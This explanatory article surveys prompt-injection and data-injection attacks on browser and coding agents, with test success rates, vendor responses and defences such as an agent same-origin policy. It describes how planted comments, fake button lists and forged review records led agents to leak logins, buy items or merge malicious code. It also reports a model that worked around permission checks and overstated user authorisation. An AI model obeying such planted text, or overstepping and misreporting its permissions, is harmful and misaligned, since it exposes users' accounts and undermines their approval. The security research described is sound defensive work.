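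The newest browser figure comes from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for browser agents across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for two later Anthropic models, notes a further improvement against indirect injection but gives no browser figure.

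| Date | What Anthropic tested | Attacks | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First preview of the extension | 123 test cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Extension with Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests changed between rows, so the table does not measure progress exactly, but the improvement is too large for those changes alone to explain. A result of 0 out of 129 does not prove immunity. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers will also try things that Anthropic did not.

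### Keeping websites apart

The same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995, lets a user safely have a bank open in one tab and a dubious website in another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script from one origin cannot read data that belongs to another, so code on the dubious site cannot look up the user's bank balance. The policy does not restrict the user, who can still copy the balance from one tab and paste it into the other.

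Like the user, an agent can read both sites, remember what it read and type it anywhere. If text on the dubious site leads the agent to copy the balance across, no script has broken the policy, so the browser does not intervene.

In Capitella's 2024 example of this kind of attack, a shopping agent was sent to fetch a login code. A year later, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* demonstrated a very similar attack on Comet. The user asks for a summary of a Reddit thread in which one comment contains hidden instructions. The agent looks up the user's email address, requests a login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail and posts both in a Reddit reply, which lets the attacker take over the account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was developing its own browser agent, but the demonstration doesn't depend on trusting their motives. In October 2025, their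 *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* added further attacks on Comet and on a browser called Fellou, and described the problem as systemic.

The security company Trail of Bits found the same weakness in several unnamed browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) explains that the agents automatically reuse the user's cookies, so instructions on one site can make them fetch private data from another. In one test, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to leak the names of the user's contacts.

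Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content the agent has read. If the list had one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it had two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. This rule would have stopped the attack on Comet before the agent reached Gmail. It would also stop an agent that had read one shop's prices from opening another shop's site to compare them.

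In April 2026, researchers at the University of Washington presented a study of seven browsers. In four of them, the agent created ways around the policy. The researchers carried out an attack on Atlas in which a website embedded in another page, as an advertisement might be, stole information from that page. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Claude in Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Google's Gemini, but did not carry them out. Agents with fewer permissions were generally safer, and Firefox's, which could do the least, was the least risky.

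These studies show that attacks can work, but not how often. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate. An agent first did a task involving private data on one mock website, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then a task on a second site, where the researchers had planted a request for that data. Their results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. Comet, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked in 92 of 150. When the researchers removed the planted request, agents that visited the two sites in turn leaked nothing.

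These rates are far higher than Anthropic's, even though the attack texts did not adapt to the browsers. However, the test made the attacker's task easier because the agent already had the private data in its history and had a reason to write something on the second site. Comet also uses Perplexity's safeguards rather than Anthropic's, so a low rate for a model in its developer's own product may not carry over to other products that use the model.

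### Zenity's attacks and the vendors' responses

In August 2026, the AI security company Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat conference. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes attacks on two of these products, OpenAI's Atlas and Claude in Chrome. In one attack on Atlas, a comment on the social network X turned a routine request into phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards kept the agent from pressing the purchase button, but the order went through another way. With Claude in Chrome, a user who asked for a summary of new emails lost the contents of the mailbox and control of several accounts.

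Zenity reported the Claude attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, at least six months before Opus 5. The attacks therefore don't contradict the 0% result, though that result doesn't show that they would fail now.

The vendors responded to the four sets of findings in very different ways:

| Findings | Products | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Brave, 2025 | Comet | Perplexity issued fixes within days; Brave later found them incomplete |
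| Trail of Bits, January 2026 | Several, unnamed | The vendors declined coordinated disclosure |
| University of Washington, April 2026 | Seven browsers | OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report; Anthropic and Firefox did not reply; Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed it |
| Zenity, August 2026 | Five products | OpenAI acknowledged the report; Anthropic classed it as "informative"; some vendors issued patches and others called the behaviour intended |

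According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Perplexity blocked its agent's access to the user's files after one of Zenity's reports, and Zenity bypassed the fix twice. A vendor can block a particular attack route, but developers design these agents to read one site and act on another.

### Does human approval still work?

Not every product has adopted human approval, the defence that Capitella's team called the gold standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)*, a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet kept acting without approval once the user had started it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents ask before certain actions, but Notebookcheck reports that Zenity's attack on Claude succeeded even when the agent was set to ask before acting.

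Approval can fail even when the user is careful. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that Claude in Chrome asked users to confirm a click without telling them which element it would click or why, so they could not make a sensible decision. In coding agents, the request included the model's reasons, but the attacker's text had already misled the model, so the reasons made a harmful action look safe.

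Approval also works only if the model cannot approve its own actions. According to the commentary on Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks and overstated what the user had authorised.

This narrows Capitella's recommendation but doesn't make it wrong. Ordinary program code should decide when to ask the user for approval and should show what the action will really do. Wang and colleagues built a version of this for BrowserOS, an open-source browser. Their software labels each piece of data with the website it came from and interrupts the agent only when it is about to write one site's data into another. Leaks in their benchmark fell to zero if the user refused the requests, and the agent was at most 6% slower. A request such as "send data from your bank to Reddit?" is much easier to judge than one to confirm a click. This approach does not stop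 attacks that stay within one site, such as WithSecure's attacks on a mailbox and on GitHub.

### Agent Data Injection and the design patterns

The design patterns that Capitella recommended in 2025 limit what an agent can do after it reads a malicious instruction. Choi and colleagues studied attacks that contain no such instruction, which they call Agent Data Injection. The attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or which button a number refers to. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with wrong information.

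Many browser agents number the elements of a page, as Taxy AI did. Choi and colleagues wrote a product review containing text that looked like another entry in the agent's list of buttons. The entry was labelled "Read More" but had the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tried to read more of them and bought the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on Atlas, which gave elements random identifiers that an attacker could not guess.

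Another of their attacks resembles Capitella's 2023 bookshop tests, in which he forged the record of the agent's own work. A user asks a coding agent to review a pull request and merge it if it is safe. The description of the pull request contains a fake record of a review in which the code was harmless. The agent treats the review as done and merges the real, malicious code. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

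To compare defences, Choi and colleagues ran 108 Agent Data Injection attacks and 935 ordinary injections against an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with simulated email, banking and other tools. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence, which supports the developers' claim that training works against the attacks Capitella demonstrated. But Agent Data Injection succeeded 49.1% of the time.

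The plan-then-execute pattern lowered the rate only to 40.7%. A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker who wants a step that is already in it, such as a merge. The dual LLM pattern lowered the rate only to 25.0%, because the model that reads untrusted text still passed on false facts.

The only defence that stopped every attack tracked where each piece of data came from and restricted how the agent could use it, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random identifiers, like those in Atlas, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks, but 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. The patterns remain useful against the attacks they were meant for, but they do not make it safe to act on facts that a stranger may have supplied.

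### Attacks on real users and the end of Atlas

All the attacks described so far were demonstrations or tests, and none of the reports identifies a real victim. OpenAI's account of Atlas discusses attackers outside the company only in general terms and mentions no user who lost money or data. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a hijacked agent sends valid requests from the user's browser, so the user and the website may both fail to connect a loss with the agent.

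An attack success rate cannot fill this gap, because it measures only how often attacks succeed once an agent encounters them. A user's risk also depends on what the agent can access and on how often it encounters attacks, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how often that happens.

OpenAI closed Atlas for reasons other than security. In July 2026, it announced that the browser would stop working on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the company was cutting side projects and moving Atlas's features into a ChatGPT desktop "super app". OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* also directs users to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, and lists support for logging in to accounts among the new app's improvements. The attacks on Atlas may not work on its successors, but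 an agent that can log in to its user's accounts raises the same security question.

### How low is low enough?

Anthropic and its critics disagree more about how to respond to the attack success rates than about the rates themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic launched a new version of its extension while acknowledging that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Willison, whose blog supplied Capitella's pirate example, had called the earlier 11.2% rate "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that it was reasonable to release such agents without complete protection, or to expect ordinary users to judge the risk.

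OpenAI's comparison with scams is the best argument for accepting an attack success rate above zero. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and companies still give their employees email accounts. But a text that works on one copy of an agent may work on every other copy. At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker whose email reached 10,000 agents could expect about 140 successes, at almost no extra cost per victim. A single user whose agent reads one such email a year would face a 1.4% chance of a successful attack that year.

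The answer also depends on the account. A wrong item in a shopping basket is easy to remove, but a mailbox receives codes for logging in to other accounts, which is why both Brave and Zenity targeted it. David Kohlbrenner, one of the University of Washington researchers, advises against trusting these agents in any browser that holds the user's email or bank credentials. Zenity's Stav Cohen recommends keeping them out of the user's main mailbox, GitHub and cloud services. OpenAI was less strict, recommending logged-out mode for any task that didn't need an account and narrow instructions for tasks that did.

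Willison has since found uses for an agent himself. In December 2025, he logged in to the internet services company Cloudflare and asked Claude in Chrome to find a setting he had forgotten, which took it one minute and 45 seconds. He wrote that he had watched the agent "like a hawk", and he called the experience very positive but remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category. In February 2026, he had it add percentages to a chart on a public website. Neither task involved an attacker, so the two successes don't show whether the agent is secure.
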